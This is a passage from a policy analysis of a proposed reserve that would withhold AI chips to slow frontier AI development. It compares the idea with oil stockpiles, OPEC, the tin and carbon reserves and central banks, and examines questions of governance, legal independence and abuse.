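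The final training run is even easier to protect. If a developer divides its research compute as OpenAI did in 2024, it can double the compute for its next flagship model by cutting experiments only 11%. The model would then come out on time, and the damage to research would show up in later models. Officials who judged the reserve by the next few releases might wrongly conclude that it wasn't working.

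Developers could also pool their chips. If two companies with equal compute merged, they could train a model with twice the compute that either had alone. When training compute grows fivefold a year, that doubling equals about five months of growth. A government could block the merger, but would find it harder to stop one developer from renting another's machines or outbidding smaller firms for cloud capacity.

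Developers can also make up for missing chips by training for longer, but they have little room left to do so. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. It expects them to reach nine months around 2027 and thinks longer runs would make little economic sense. A longer run also delays the model, which is the purpose of the reserve.

Copying rivals' methods would help less. Epoch AI doubts that this can make up for a tenfold gap in compute, partly because a company still has to train its own model. And if a shortage hits every developer equally, there is nobody further ahead to copy, except perhaps a developer with chips from outside the reserve.

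### How much delay a withholding share buys

The world's total AI computing capacity multiplies by about 3.3 each year, according to another Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. At that rate, users with 100 units of capacity now would have 330 in a year. If a reserve kept half of the 230 new units, users would have 215.

The table shows how far behind frontier developers would be at the end of that year. It assumes that chips are the limiting factor, that chipmakers don't increase production in response, and that the reserve releases nothing. In the last column, developers start with Anthropic's 60–40 split and, if needed to keep research on schedule, give customers no more compute than at the start of the year.

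| Share of new chips withheld | Compute in use, compared with no reserve | Delay if efficiency gains slow in step with compute | Delay if efficiency triples anyway | Delay if efficiency triples and customers go short first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 83% | 1.9 months | 1.0 month | none |
| 50% | 65% | 4.3 months | 2.2 months | 0.6 months |
| 75% | 48% | 7.4 months | 3.9 months | 2.7 months |
| 100% | 30% | 12 months | 6.2 months | 6.2 months |

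Withholding half of a year's new chips could therefore plausibly delay frontier AI by anywhere from a few weeks to a little over four months. The stock model gave a delay of five months for a similar policy, but it counted only physical chips and assumed that their number grew more slowly. If efficiency grew tenfold a year regardless of chip supply, the delays in the fourth column would be about a third shorter. Withholding a quarter of the new chips might not delay frontier research at all, because customers could absorb the whole loss and still have nearly twice as much compute as at the start of the year.

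If a reserve withholds the same share of new chips every year, the delay it causes has a limit. If it takes half, users' compute approaches half of what it would otherwise have been and then grows just as fast. The delay never exceeds the time computing capacity takes to double, which is about seven months at the present rate. If efficiency triples every year with or without the reserve, the limit is about 3.6 months.

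Delays of several years, like those Whitfill and colleagues forecast, require compute growth to stay slower year after year. To limit users' computing power to doubling each year, the reserve would have to withhold 57% of new chips in the first year, 74% in the second and 84% in the third. By then it would hold about three and a half times as much computing power as all users combined.

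## What oil reserves and other stockpiles show

A compute reserve that kept half of the world's new chips would be far larger, relative to annual production, than the oil reserve people usually compare it to. The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve held about 650 million barrels of crude oil in November 2018. Kilian and Zhou (2019), in *Does Drawing Down the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve Help Stabilize Oil Prices?*, equated that with seven days of world production. To withhold half of a year's oil, a government would have needed a reserve 26 times as large. The oil reserve is more useful as evidence of how a government fills and empties a stockpile, and of what politicians do once they control one.

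### How the oil reserve works

Congress created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 1975, after the oil embargoes of that decade, to protect against a sudden loss of supply. The oil sits in 60 salt caverns at four sites in Texas and Louisiana. To release it, workers pump water into the bottom of a cavern, and the oil rises out through a well. According to *Energy Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, the design requirements are that the reserve begin delivering oil within 13 days of an order and sustain 4.4 million barrels a day for up to 90 days. It can release oil about six times faster than it can take it in.

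According to the Congressional Research Service, the government bought most of the oil or received it as royalties in kind, meaning that companies pumping oil from federal land and waters paid in barrels instead of cash. Congress repealed the authority for these royalties in 2013. For a compute reserve, the government could similarly ask for chips in return for subsidizing chip plants. But the 2022 CHIPS Act provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, and even if chipmakers repaid all of it in chips, that would cover less than a fifth of the $215 billion needed to buy half of Nvidia's yearly output.

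The president can order a full emergency release only after finding that a severe interruption in energy supply or the country's international obligations require it. The Department of Energy's *Statutory Authority for an SPR Drawdown* sets out the law, which defines a severe interruption as a national shortage of significant scope and duration that may do major harm to safety or the economy. An emergency that cuts supply and sharply raises prices also counts if the higher prices are likely to do major economic harm. For lesser shortages, the president may release up to 30 million barrels over 60 days, but may not take the reserve below 252.4 million barrels.

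This test would not work for chips. A compute reserve would itself cause the shortage and the price rise, so the legal conditions for a release would be met almost as soon as it began withholding chips. The law governing the reserve would have to tie releases to the risks of AI, which are much harder to measure than a loss of oil supply.

The government can sell the oil to the highest bidders or lend it. In a loan, which the Department of Energy calls an exchange, a company takes oil now and later returns the same amount plus extra barrels as a premium. Officials used exchanges for the release after war with Iran broke out in February 2026. They planned to lend 172 million barrels and get back about 200 million, according to Rigzone's *USA Strategic Petroleum Reserve is 56 Percent Empty*. The department's *Energy Department Issues RFP to Advance President Trump’s 172-Million-Barrel Strategic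 Petroleum Reserve* put the premium on earlier exchanges in the series at 26%.

A reserve that lent chips at a 26% premium would lose money. If performance per dollar improves by 45% a year, a developer that borrowed 100 chips could buy 126 equally good ones a year later for about 87% of what the first 100 had cost. The reserve would have to ask for 145 chips to recover the value of its loan, before interest. An exchange would also give developers chips now and take them back later, while a body trying to slow developers down would want to do the opposite.

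During the pandemic, the department did the reverse. Demand for oil had collapsed and producers had nowhere to store it, so the reserve took in 32 million barrels starting in 2020 and gave back 29.5 million in 2021, keeping the rest. This is the closest the oil reserve has come to what a compute reserve would do. But unlike the oil companies, which handed over barrels they couldn't sell, AI developers would be giving up chips they badly wanted.

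Companies don't always take all the oil a reserve offers. In March 2026, the Department of Energy invited companies to borrow 86 million barrels (*Energy Department Initiates Strategic Petroleum Reserve Emergency Exchange to Stabilize Global Oil*, 2026). They took about 45 million, although oil was trading above $100 a barrel (Bloomberg, *First US Oil Barrels From Emergency Release to Hit Market*, 2026). Developers might likewise leave chips in a reserve if they had no powered buildings to put them in.

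### A barrel burns once

If the government releases a million barrels of oil a day for six months, it adds nothing to supply in the seventh month, whereas a million chips can still be running years after their release. Releasing too much oil wastes part of the stockpile, but releasing too many chips raises the amount of computing developers can do every day until the chips wear out or become obsolete.

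An oil reserve can do nothing about the next crisis once it is empty, while an empty compute reserve would lose only its ability to speed AI up and could still slow it by buying new chips. By the start of December 2026, the US oil reserve was down to 270.5 million barrels, about the level of August 1982, according to Scripps News' *US emergency oil stockpile plunges to lows not seen since 1982*. That left about 18 million barrels above the legal floor for a limited release. Analysts expected the total to fall to about 240 million, and some doubted that the caverns could safely go much lower.

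Oil also keeps nearly all its usefulness in a cavern, while chips become less useful as they age. But the reserve can earn rent on chips while it holds them, whereas it earns nothing from oil until someone takes it out.

Even a stockpile that keeps well needs working equipment. By 2014, a large part of the oil reserve's pumps and pipes had reached or passed the end of their 25-year design life, and the department had been putting off maintenance for 15 years for lack of money. It planned to finish a $1.4 billion refurbishment between 2022 and 2024. GAO found in May 2026 that the work would last into 2028 and that the department had dropped one of the four sites from the project. Congress had not set a target size for the reserve, and the department had last completed a long-term review in 2016. Data centres that stood idle for years could easily suffer the same neglect, whereas tenants using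 the chips would at least report problems such as failed cooling.

### What releases did to prices

Economists can't measure how an oil release affects the price by comparing prices before and after, because governments release oil when prices are already moving, and prices may later fall for other reasons. After the release during the 1991 Gulf War, the Department of Energy credited the reserve with helping to calm the market. Critics thought the oil had come too late, and that military success and extra production by other oil exporters had brought the price down.

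Kilian and Zhou tried to separate these causes with a vector autoregression, a set of equations that relates each variable to past values of all the variables. They used monthly data from October 1977 to October 2018 on world oil production, economic activity, oil stocks, the real price of oil and changes in the US reserve. They estimated that, on average, policy surprises accounted for 55% of the variation in those reserve changes, and responses to the oil market accounted for the rest. They then added up the effects of the surprises in each episode to estimate what the oil price would have been without them.

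| Emergency | Oil sold from the US reserve | Estimated fall in the real price per barrel | Time after the intervention began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1990–91 | 17.3 million barrels | $2 | 7 months |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | 11.0 million barrels | $3 | 3 months |
| Libya, 2011 | 30.6 million barrels | $12 | 4 months |

The 2011 sale was less than twice as large as the 1991 sale, but its estimated effect on the price was six times as large, so officials could hardly have predicted the effect from the number of barrels. These estimates are medians from models that depend on assumptions about how the oil market works, which is why Kilian and Zhou tried three sets of assumptions.

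Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Newell and Prest (2017), also using a vector autoregression, estimated that releasing 10 million barrels temporarily lowers the price by 2–3%, and that past releases had cut it by as much as 15–20%. Stevens (2014) found no link between releases and prices. Kilian and Zhou objected that such studies relied on partial methods, such as fixing in advance the order in which variables affect one another or inferring the effect from futures prices around an announcement.

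The US Treasury estimated in July 2022 that releases from American and allied oil reserves that year had lowered the price of gasoline by 17 to 42 cents a gallon, or roughly 3% to 8% of the peak price of about $5. The Treasury was assessing its own administration's policy, but the estimate is modest enough to be believable.

The evidence on 2026 is weaker. *US emergency oil stockpile tumbles to lowest since the Reagan administration* (Egan, 2026) reports that in June the oil consultant Andy Lipow credited the releases, along with other governments' actions, with keeping oil below $150 a barrel. That is one analyst's judgement about what the price would have been without those measures. Gasoline fell by almost 68 cents a gallon in November, but Scripps News attributed this to calmer oil futures, better refinery output and the usual autumn drop in demand.

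Kilian and Zhou's most relevant result for a compute reserve is their estimate that expanding the oil reserve between 2001 and 2005 raised the price of oil by only $4 a barrel after 43 months. But the government bought only a day or two's worth of world production over about four years, so the estimate is a poor guide to what would happen if a government bought half of all new chips.

Private companies can also offset what a government does with its stockpile. Kilian and Zhou found that private oil stocks tended to rise in the short run when the government released oil, though not by enough to change their main conclusions. If a government withheld chips, companies could offset this by keeping their old ones running longer. This would help them most in the early cycles, because they can't put off retiring chips indefinitely.

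### Sales for revenue and releases before elections

Congress has repeatedly sold emergency oil to pay for other things. Between fiscal years 2017 and 2023, it had the Department of Energy sell 119.1 million barrels to fund other federal priorities and another 21.8 million to pay for the reserve's refurbishment. Sales in the 1990s bring the total to nearly 170 million barrels, almost as much as the record emergency release of 2022. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *GAO Confirms NTUF Warnings on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* argues that Congress used the reserve as a "legislative ATM" and left taxpayers with the larger cost of refilling it.

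After the 2022 release, Congress cancelled planned sales of 140 million barrels of oil, but in return it took back $10.4 billion that the release had earned, or about $74 for each barrel in the cancelled sales. As of May 2026, another 92.6 million barrels were still due to be sold by 2031.

Legislators would be much more tempted to sell a reserve holding half a year's supply of AI chips. In 2018, the White House proposed selling half of the oil reserve over a decade and expected to raise $16.6 billion. Half a year's supply of Nvidia chips costs about 13 times as much. Legislators could also reasonably argue that they should sell the chips before they lost more value. If they did, the timing of any speedup in AI would depend on the federal deficit, however worried the reserve's operators were. A law could require any proceeds to go back into the reserve, but a later Congress could change it.

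Presidents may also be tempted to release oil for political gain. In *Stocks of oil in US Strategic Petroleum Reserve falls to lowest*, Somasekhar and Gardner (2026) report that Republican lawmakers worried in 2022 that President Biden was using the release of 180 million barrels as a "political tool". The Biden administration denied it. Donald Trump attacked Biden for draining the reserve before that year's midterm elections, but Egan reported that by June 2026 Trump's officials were draining it even faster ahead of the next midterms.

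The timing doesn't prove that either president was trying to win votes, since both releases followed a war that disrupted oil supplies. A release can also be too large without a political motive. Bob McNally, who runs an energy consultancy, thinks the Biden administration released too much because the invasion of Ukraine disrupted supply less than the market had feared. But voters could not easily tell whether a release was political, and a compute reserve would make that even harder. With reviews every six months, one in four would fall in the six months before a federal election. A president might want to release chips to lift the stock market, or to withhold them if voters were worried about losing their jobs to AI.

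### The duty to hold stocks together

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has gotten many governments to act together. Each of its 32 member countries must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports in the previous year. The United States is now a net exporter, so the 90-day rule no longer applies to it, but its share of any joint release is still just over 40%.

In March 2026, IEA members met about eleven days into the Iran war and agreed the next day to release 400 million barrels of oil (IEA, 2026). All 32 members supported the release, the sixth joint one since the agency's founding in 1974. It equalled about 20 days of normal oil traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 million barrels a day in 2025. Members in Asia and Oceania could supply their oil immediately, while those in Europe and the Americas would start at the end of the month, according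 to an IEA update (2026).

Governments can meet the 90-day rule by requiring companies to hold oil. These stocks supplied 116.6 million barrels of the 2026 release, according to Daily Sabah's *IEA says over 400 million barrels from reserves to enter market soon* (2026). A government could similarly order cloud companies to keep some of their chips out of frontier work. This would save the government the cost of buying chips, but the companies would want compensation and inspectors would have to visit many more sites.

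IEA members have an easier task than members of a compute reserve would. They share an interest in lower oil prices during a crisis, and a country that releases less than its share mostly leaves the others to release more. If several countries were withholding chips, one that secretly released its share could move ahead of the rest in AI. That incentive is closer to the one oil exporters face.

### OPEC and the temptation to cheat

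The methods of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, are closer to those of a compute reserve because it holds back supply to move a market. Since 1982, its members have often agreed on production quotas, but each can gain by exceeding its own. Suppose 1% more oil on the world market lowers the price by 5%. A member that produces 5% of the world's oil and raises its output by a fifth will add 1% to world supply. It sells 20% more oil at a price 5% lower, so its revenue rises by 14%, while every member that kept to its quota loses 5% of its revenue.

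Members have behaved much as this example predicts. The political scientist Jeff Colgan, in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), found that OPEC as a group exceeded its quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009, and that membership did little to restrain production. Saudi Arabia tried to hold up the price largely by itself, cutting its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 3 million in the summer of 1985. It then gave up and raised production, and the price of oil more than halved within months.

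A compute reserve would avoid part of this problem because it would pay for the chips it withheld. An OPEC member loses a sale when it leaves oil in the ground, but Nvidia would be paid whether its chips went to a developer or a warehouse. The reserve could also count chips as they left a few factories, whereas OPEC relies partly on outside estimates of what its members produce. Governments that wanted more compute for their own companies could still cheat by using chips stored on their territory or quietly relaxing the rules on permitted work. Those with a chip industry could also make more chips.

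OPEC also has a different aim. It cuts production to raise revenue, so it can stop once the price is high enough. A compute reserve would aim to make developers use fewer chips, and high prices would matter only if they had that effect. OPEC is therefore weak support for Sastry and colleagues' claim that a compute reserve is feasible, since OPEC's members often failed to maintain even cuts that were supposed to make them richer.

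### The tin stockpile that ran out of money

The International Tin Council shows what can happen to a body that buys a commodity without enough money behind it. Its members were the governments of countries that produced or consumed tin. It kept the price within an agreed range by limiting exports and running a buffer stock. The stock's manager bought tin when the price fell towards the bottom of the range and sold it when the price neared the top.

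By the early 1980s, the council was defending a price that was too high. Mines outside the agreement, particularly in Brazil, produced more tin, while packaging companies switched from tinplate to aluminium. The manager kept buying with borrowed money and contracts for later delivery. On 24 October 1985, he told the London Metal Exchange that he had run out of funds. The exchange suspended tin trading until 1989, and the price roughly halved. Banks and brokers claimed about £900 million, but Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that they could not make the member governments pay the council's debts.

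A compute reserve that promised to keep a fixed share of production would be making a similar open-ended commitment. If chip output grew by 30% every six months, as in the earlier stock model, the cost of buying half would rise by 69% a year even at constant prices, for example from $215 billion to $363 billion. The reserve's own orders would also encourage chipmakers to expand, much as the council's high price encouraged miners.

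When the tin council ran out of money and stopped buying, miners and traders suffered most. If a compute reserve ran out of money, developers could suddenly buy all the new chips, and creditors might force the reserve to sell its old ones too. That would cause the kind of jump in AI the reserve was meant to prevent. The law creating the reserve could reduce this risk by banning borrowing against the chips and requiring enough cash to taper purchases over several review cycles. Some risk would remain, because the legislature would still have to keep paying as the bill grew.

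### A reserve that follows published thresholds

The European Union's Market Stability Reserve withholds carbon permits without buying them. Power stations, factories and airlines covered by the EU carbon market need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments sell many permits at auction. After the 2008 recession, companies had far more permits than they needed, and the price stayed low for years. Since 2019, the reserve has absorbed part of the surplus by reducing the number of permits that governments auction.

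Officials have little choice about how many permits the reserve takes in or releases. Each year, the European Commission publishes the number in circulation. Under rules the EU adopted in 2023, the reserve takes in 24% of that number if it is above 1,096 million, or only the excess over 833 million if it is between 833 million and 1,096 million. If fewer than 400 million permits are in circulation, the reserve releases 100 million.

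The middle band fixed a flaw in the original design. The reserve used to take a percentage of the entire surplus as soon as the surplus passed 833 million permits. At the 24% rate, a single permit above that line would have removed about 200 million from the auctions, so traders had good reason to worry about tiny changes in the count. A compute reserve would have the same flaw if it withheld no chips at one capability score and half of all chips at a score one point higher. It could avoid this by withholding gradually more as the score rose.

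The carbon reserve's count is more reliable than any measure of AI risk because every permit is recorded in an official register, but the reserve responds slowly. The Commission publishes the count several months after the end of the year it covers, and the resulting change in auctions runs from September to the following August. Some of the effect therefore comes 20 months after the end of the year counted. That delay is workable for carbon markets, but several generations of frontier models might come out in the same time.

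The greatest difference is cost. The EU creates the permits, so withholding them loses it auction revenue but doesn't require paying a manufacturer. Storing them is free, and on 1 January 2023 the EU cancelled about 2.5 billion of them at once. To make a delay permanent, a government with a compute reserve would have to destroy or abandon chips that taxpayers had bought. The permits also limit pollution directly, since a company breaks the law if it emits more than its permits allow, but a developer that gets no new chips can still legally train a better model on the ones it has.

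## Who decides: mandate, independence and the comparison with central banks

Congress has sold oil from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve to pay for unrelated spending, and presidents have released oil from it in the months before elections. Politicians are similarly tempted to keep interest rates low, because low rates please voters before prices start to rise. Most rich countries therefore let a central bank that politicians can't direct set interest rates. Sastry and colleagues cite central banks as evidence that a compute reserve is feasible, and note that governments try to keep these banks independent of party politics and private business.

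### What a reserve could copy

A central bank has a mandate, which is a goal set by law. US law requires the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Its policy committee normally meets eight times a year on dates it announces well in advance, then publishes its decision and its reasons. A compute reserve could adopt this routine with few changes.

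The Fed's terms of office would be harder to copy. Its seven governors serve 14-year terms, with one ending every two years, so a president can normally expect to fill only two seats in four years. Someone who joined a reserve's board for 14 years in 2027 would still be voting in 2040, when much of what they knew about AI when they joined would be out of date. Six-year terms would bring in fresher knowledge, but a president would then fill four or five of the seven seats in a single term. With either term length, the president in office when the reserve opened would choose the whole first board.

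A compute reserve should not give AI companies the role that commercial banks have in the Federal Reserve. Commercial banks own the Fed's 12 regional banks, whose presidents help to set interest rates. If AI companies had the same role in a compute reserve, they would help decide how many chips they received.

Economists distinguish between a central bank's freedom to choose its goal and its freedom to choose the means. The British government sets an inflation target of 2%, and the Bank of England decides what interest rate will meet it. The European Central Bank has more freedom, because the EU treaties require it to keep prices stable and it decided to define that as 2% inflation.

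The law should probably set a reserve's goal and leave only the means to its board, because how fast society ought to change is a political question. If the law told the board only to keep AI to a "safe pace", the board would have to decide what that meant, and so would choose the goal as well. The law could avoid this by setting a numerical target, such as a doubling of users' computing power each year.

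Central banks tried something similar in the 1970s, when several of them set targets for the growth of the money supply. Total spending equals the amount of money multiplied by how often people spend it. In the early 1980s that frequency changed unexpectedly, and the Fed stopped relying on its money targets. Algorithmic efficiency could cause the same trouble for a reserve. Suppose the board meets its target of doubling users' compute. Effective compute grows sixfold if efficiency triples, but twentyfold if efficiency grows tenfold.

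### Why developers might not believe a promise to withhold chips

In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a well-meaning government may have good reason to break its own promises. In one of their examples, a government would rather nobody built on a flood plain, so it says it won't pay for flood defences. But people know that the government will want to protect the houses once enough of them are standing, so they build anyway. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to follow when the time comes.

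Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in 1983. In a simple version of their model, the government gains b for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected, because surprise inflation temporarily raises employment. Inflation of π percent also does harm equal to (a/2)π². Whatever people expect, the government does best by choosing π = b/a. If b is 4 and a is 1, it chooses 4%. But people can work this out and expect 4%, so there is no surprise. The government gets no extra jobs and suffers harm of 8. If it could have bound itself to zero inflation, it would have suffered no harm.

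A promise to withhold chips is more like the flood plain example. Suppose keeping a stockpile off the market for two years is worth 10 to the government. If developers believe the government will do so, they don't build data centres for those chips. An early release would then be worth only 6, because few of the chips could be plugged in, so the government keeps its promise. If developers don't believe the promise, they build the data centres. An early release is then worth 14, so the government releases the chips. Developers who want the chips early therefore have a reason to build as if they will get them.

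The temptation to release chips may also last longer than the temptation to inflate. In Barro and Gordon's model, the government gains nothing from inflation once people expect it, but a government that releases chips gets faster AI progress even if people expected the release. Breaking its promise still does damage, because hospitals and power companies will be slower to strengthen their defences if they don't trust the timetable, and other countries will be less willing to hold back their own chips.

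In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed reducing inflation by appointing a central banker who dislikes it more than the public does. If the weight the banker puts on inflation, a, is 4 instead of 1, inflation falls from 4% to 1%, and the harm to the public falls from 8 to 0.5. But this banker does too little to protect jobs when the economy suffers a shock. A reserve could similarly appoint people who worry about AI more than most voters do, but they might refuse to release chips that researchers urgently needed to develop drugs in a pandemic.

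Rogoff's remedy also depends on politicians always pushing in the same direction. Firms would press a reserve to release chips, and voters might join them if they wanted cheaper AI services or a stronger economy. But if voters feared for their jobs, politicians might want to withhold more chips than the risks justified, and a board of worried people would be unlikely to resist. The board would need members who could resist both pressures, and they would be harder to identify than people who dislike inflation.

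### Where the comparison breaks down

A central bank creates money at almost no cost and usually earns enough on its assets to pay its own expenses, so the Fed, for example, doesn't depend on Congress for its budget. A compute reserve that bought half the output of Nvidia's data-centre business would need about $215 billion a year, based on sales in the quarter to October 2026. Legislators who controlled that money could control the reserve, even if its board members had long terms.

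A reserve that bought every chip and auctioned some of them might cover its costs, but it could also profit by selling fewer. If the price elasticity of private demand were 0.5, selling half as many chips would quadruple the price and double the revenue. If that money went to the Treasury, the government would have a financial reason to keep AI progress slow.

Central banks also have a widely accepted measure of success. Economists argue over details of the consumer price index, but most people accept that 8% inflation is too high when the target is 2%. If British inflation misses its target by more than one percentage point, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter explaining why. Nobody could say when the head of a compute reserve should have to write such a letter, because there is no agreed measure of a safe pace, and even good tests of AI progress can give conflicting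 results. This seems the most serious weakness in the comparison, since the public can hardly hold an independent board to account if it can't tell when the board has failed.

A central bank can also act more freely in both directions. It can create money to buy bonds, and later sell the bonds to take money out of circulation. A compute reserve can speed AI up only as far as its stock of chips allows. In the earlier stock model, the reserve could raise users' compute from 146 to 192 units after a year, which would empty it.

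The United States took more than a century to settle on an independent central bank. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts traced the idea to the Revolutionary War, when Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. Alexander Hamilton later argued that private directors would resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies" better than public officials. Congress let the First Bank of the United States expire in 1811. The president appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Andrew Jackson, who couldn't control the bank, vetoed its renewal in 1832 and then easily won re-election. Congress created the Fed in 1913, after repeated financial panics. A compute reserve would need similar trust from the start, but there is no comparable record of what happens without one.

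### Whether a president could dismiss the board

For 90 years, Congress could usually protect the members of independent agencies by allowing the president to dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended most of that protection on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, because her service didn't fit his priorities. The court upheld the firing 6–3 and overturned the 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners like her.

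On the same day, the court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that Fed governors keep their protection. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. No president had tried to fire a governor before. The court found that he first had to tell her the evidence and let her respond. It also set a substantial threshold for "cause", so that a president can't use a minor misstep as an excuse to install someone who agrees with him.

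A compute reserve would probably fall under the *Slaughter* rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for instance by issuing binding rules or suing them. A reserve that forced Google to sell TPUs, or punished chipmakers for selling to anyone else, would clearly be exercising executive power. If it only bought and sold chips, its lawyers could argue that it was just a trader, and the court did not define the outer limits of executive power. But the Fed's exception rests on a long history of independent banking, and there is no such history for chips.

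Putting the reserve inside the Fed might not give it the Fed's protection. In a footnote to the *Cook* opinion, the justices said that in upholding the Fed's present structure they were not suggesting that Congress could give it new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Adding the reserve could also endanger the Fed's own independence. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* warns that if governors lost their protection in their regulatory work, a president who disliked a governor's views on interest rates could cite a regulatory dispute as grounds for dismissal. Decisions about chips would create many more such disputes.

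Even the Fed's protection is incomplete. Trump vowed to try again to remove Cook, according to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026). He also still chooses the Fed's chair. His nominee Kevin Warsh took the post on 22 May, as Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook* reports. Brookings expects the five-justice majority to hold, but Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* notes that the Fed is still exposed to presidential threats and demands. A new compute reserve would have fewer defenders and weaker legal protection than the Fed.

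Congress could still make it harder for a president to control the board. The Congressional Research Service suggests minimum attendance rules and supermajority votes. If the president's party holds four of a reserve's seven seats and every decision needs five votes, the president needs at least one vote from outside his party. He could fire the three members outside his party, but the remaining four couldn't act.

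The effect of a president firing board members would depend on the default set by law. If chips stayed in storage until the board voted to release them, firing three members would freeze the stockpile. If chips were released unless the board voted to keep them, a president could release them all by leaving the board unable to vote. A slow automatic release, such as a tenth of the stockpile every six months, would give the president less to gain in either case.

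Congress could also create a protected advisory board, which might fall outside the *Slaughter* rule because it would give no orders. The board would publish the withholding share it recommended. The president could choose a different share but would have to explain why in public, so voters and investors would at least know that he had rejected the board's advice.

### A department, a board or a consortium

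The reserve would be easiest to set up inside a government department. The Department of Commerce already runs export controls on chips, and voters would know that the president was responsible for its decisions. But a department would not make a promise to withhold chips more believable, since a new president could reverse the policy on the first day.

An independent US board looked like the obvious alternative before June 2026. It would still have some advantages over a department, because several members would have to vote and publish their reasons, and dismissing members would attract attention. But a president can now probably replace them at will, so a board would offer far less protection than the comparison with the Fed suggests.

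A consortium of states would limit each president more, because no government could change the policy alone. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes related institutions, including an international agency to check national AI rules and a US-led project with allies to train frontier models. Access to advanced chips is a key incentive to take part in each. Belfield thinks a joint project could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single state or company, but says these institutions may take years or decades to build. He also keeps the agency that checks safety rules separate from the project that trains models. A consortium reserve should do the same, so that officials don't judge the danger of work they run themselves.

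The consortium would need a voting rule. Suppose five members have votes in proportion to the money they contribute: A has 50, B has 20, C has 15, D has 10 and E has 5.

| Votes needed to act | Smallest groups that can act | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Every member | all five | any member |
| More than half the votes | A and any one other | A alone, or the other four together |
| At least 70 votes | A and B, or A, C and either D or E | A alone, B and C, or B, D and E |
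| More than half the votes and at least three members | A and any two others | A alone, or any three others |

When a decision needs more than half the votes, E has as much influence as B, although B pays four times as much. A needs only one partner and will probably choose whichever asks for the least in return. Requiring three members to agree gives the smaller states more say, but A can block action under every rule in the table. The United States would probably insist on this power to block if it paid half the cost. Contributions are also a poor guide to bargaining power. The Netherlands might pay little, but ASML's lithography machines would give it a strong case for a veto.

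If chips are released unless all members agree to withhold them, any one member can end the slowdown. If they are withheld unless all members agree to release them, a country with no large AI company could hold back other countries' companies. A reasonable compromise might require a simple majority to withhold chips and 70 votes to release them. Members would still cast some of these votes for trade reasons rather than safety reasons.

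### Abuse and capture

Sastry and colleagues warn that society rarely gives policymakers this kind of power, and that they could misuse it in many ways. Ball notes that people with very different politics doubt whether any group should have absolute control over AI development. A reserve would have much less control than that, because it wouldn't control algorithms or existing chips, but it could still determine whether a company succeeds or fails.

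Officials might favour one developer because they trusted its managers or hoped to work there. A common ceiling on orders would limit this, especially if the reserve published every allocation and banned board members from owning AI shares or joining a developer for several years after leaving. But officials could still favour a developer within the rules by choosing when to release chips. If one company's data centre will be ready in June and its rival's in September, releasing chips in June gives the first company a three-month lead, and the board can defend the date on other grounds.

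A government could also use the reserve to punish a critic. It might reject a developer's order over a small paperwork error, much as the Supreme Court feared that a president could use any misstep as a pretext to fire a Fed governor. The law could require written reasons and let a judge restore the chips during an appeal. This would protect a company that was willing to appeal, but many would keep quiet rather than risk their next allocation. Restoring chips during an appeal would also let a company that had broken the rules keep them for longer.

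Sastry and colleagues suggest exempting small-scale computing from controls. If the reserve had to fill every order below, say, 1,000 chips, it could not deny chips to most universities, newspapers and start-ups. The exemption would need the same ownership checks as the ceiling, to stop large developers from splitting their orders.

The government might take the chips for itself. A stockpile of several million could support mass surveillance, cyberattacks or a secret frontier project. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control of a joint international AI project could help an oppressive or illegitimate government monopolise the technology. A consortium could spread its chips across several countries and require officials from at least two of them to approve any large job. This would stop a member from quietly breaking the rules, but not from seizing a data centre by force. Keeping the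 chips in boxes would slow down a government that seized them, but it would also forgo rental income and delay any legitimate release.

A reserve could also unintentionally keep the leading developer ahead. Suppose the leader has 60 units of compute and a challenger has 20. Without a reserve, the leader would buy 20 more over the next year and the challenger 40, cutting the lead from 3 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. If the reserve withholds half of each order, the lead falls only to 1.75 to 1, and if it withholds everything, the lead stays at 3 to 1. The leader might therefore lobby for a slowdown to protect its position, while giving caution as the reason. The reserve could set some chips aside for challengers, but this would bring more companies to the frontier, each of which would need supervision and have a reason to race.

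Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing controls periodically. Congress could force a review by giving the reserve a charter that expires after ten years unless lawmakers renew it. An abusive or useless reserve would then lapse without anyone having to win a vote to abolish it. But if the reserve expired with a full stockpile, all its chips could reach developers at once, so the charter would have to spread the release over several years. Developers would also know the expiry date in advance and build data centres in time for it.

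## Chips the reserve does not control

A reserve can only withhold the chips it buys, even though its board could vote to withhold half of all new chips. Frontier developers would look for other chips, both inside and outside the member countries, and a shortage that doubled prices would attract sellers.

### Ways around the reserve

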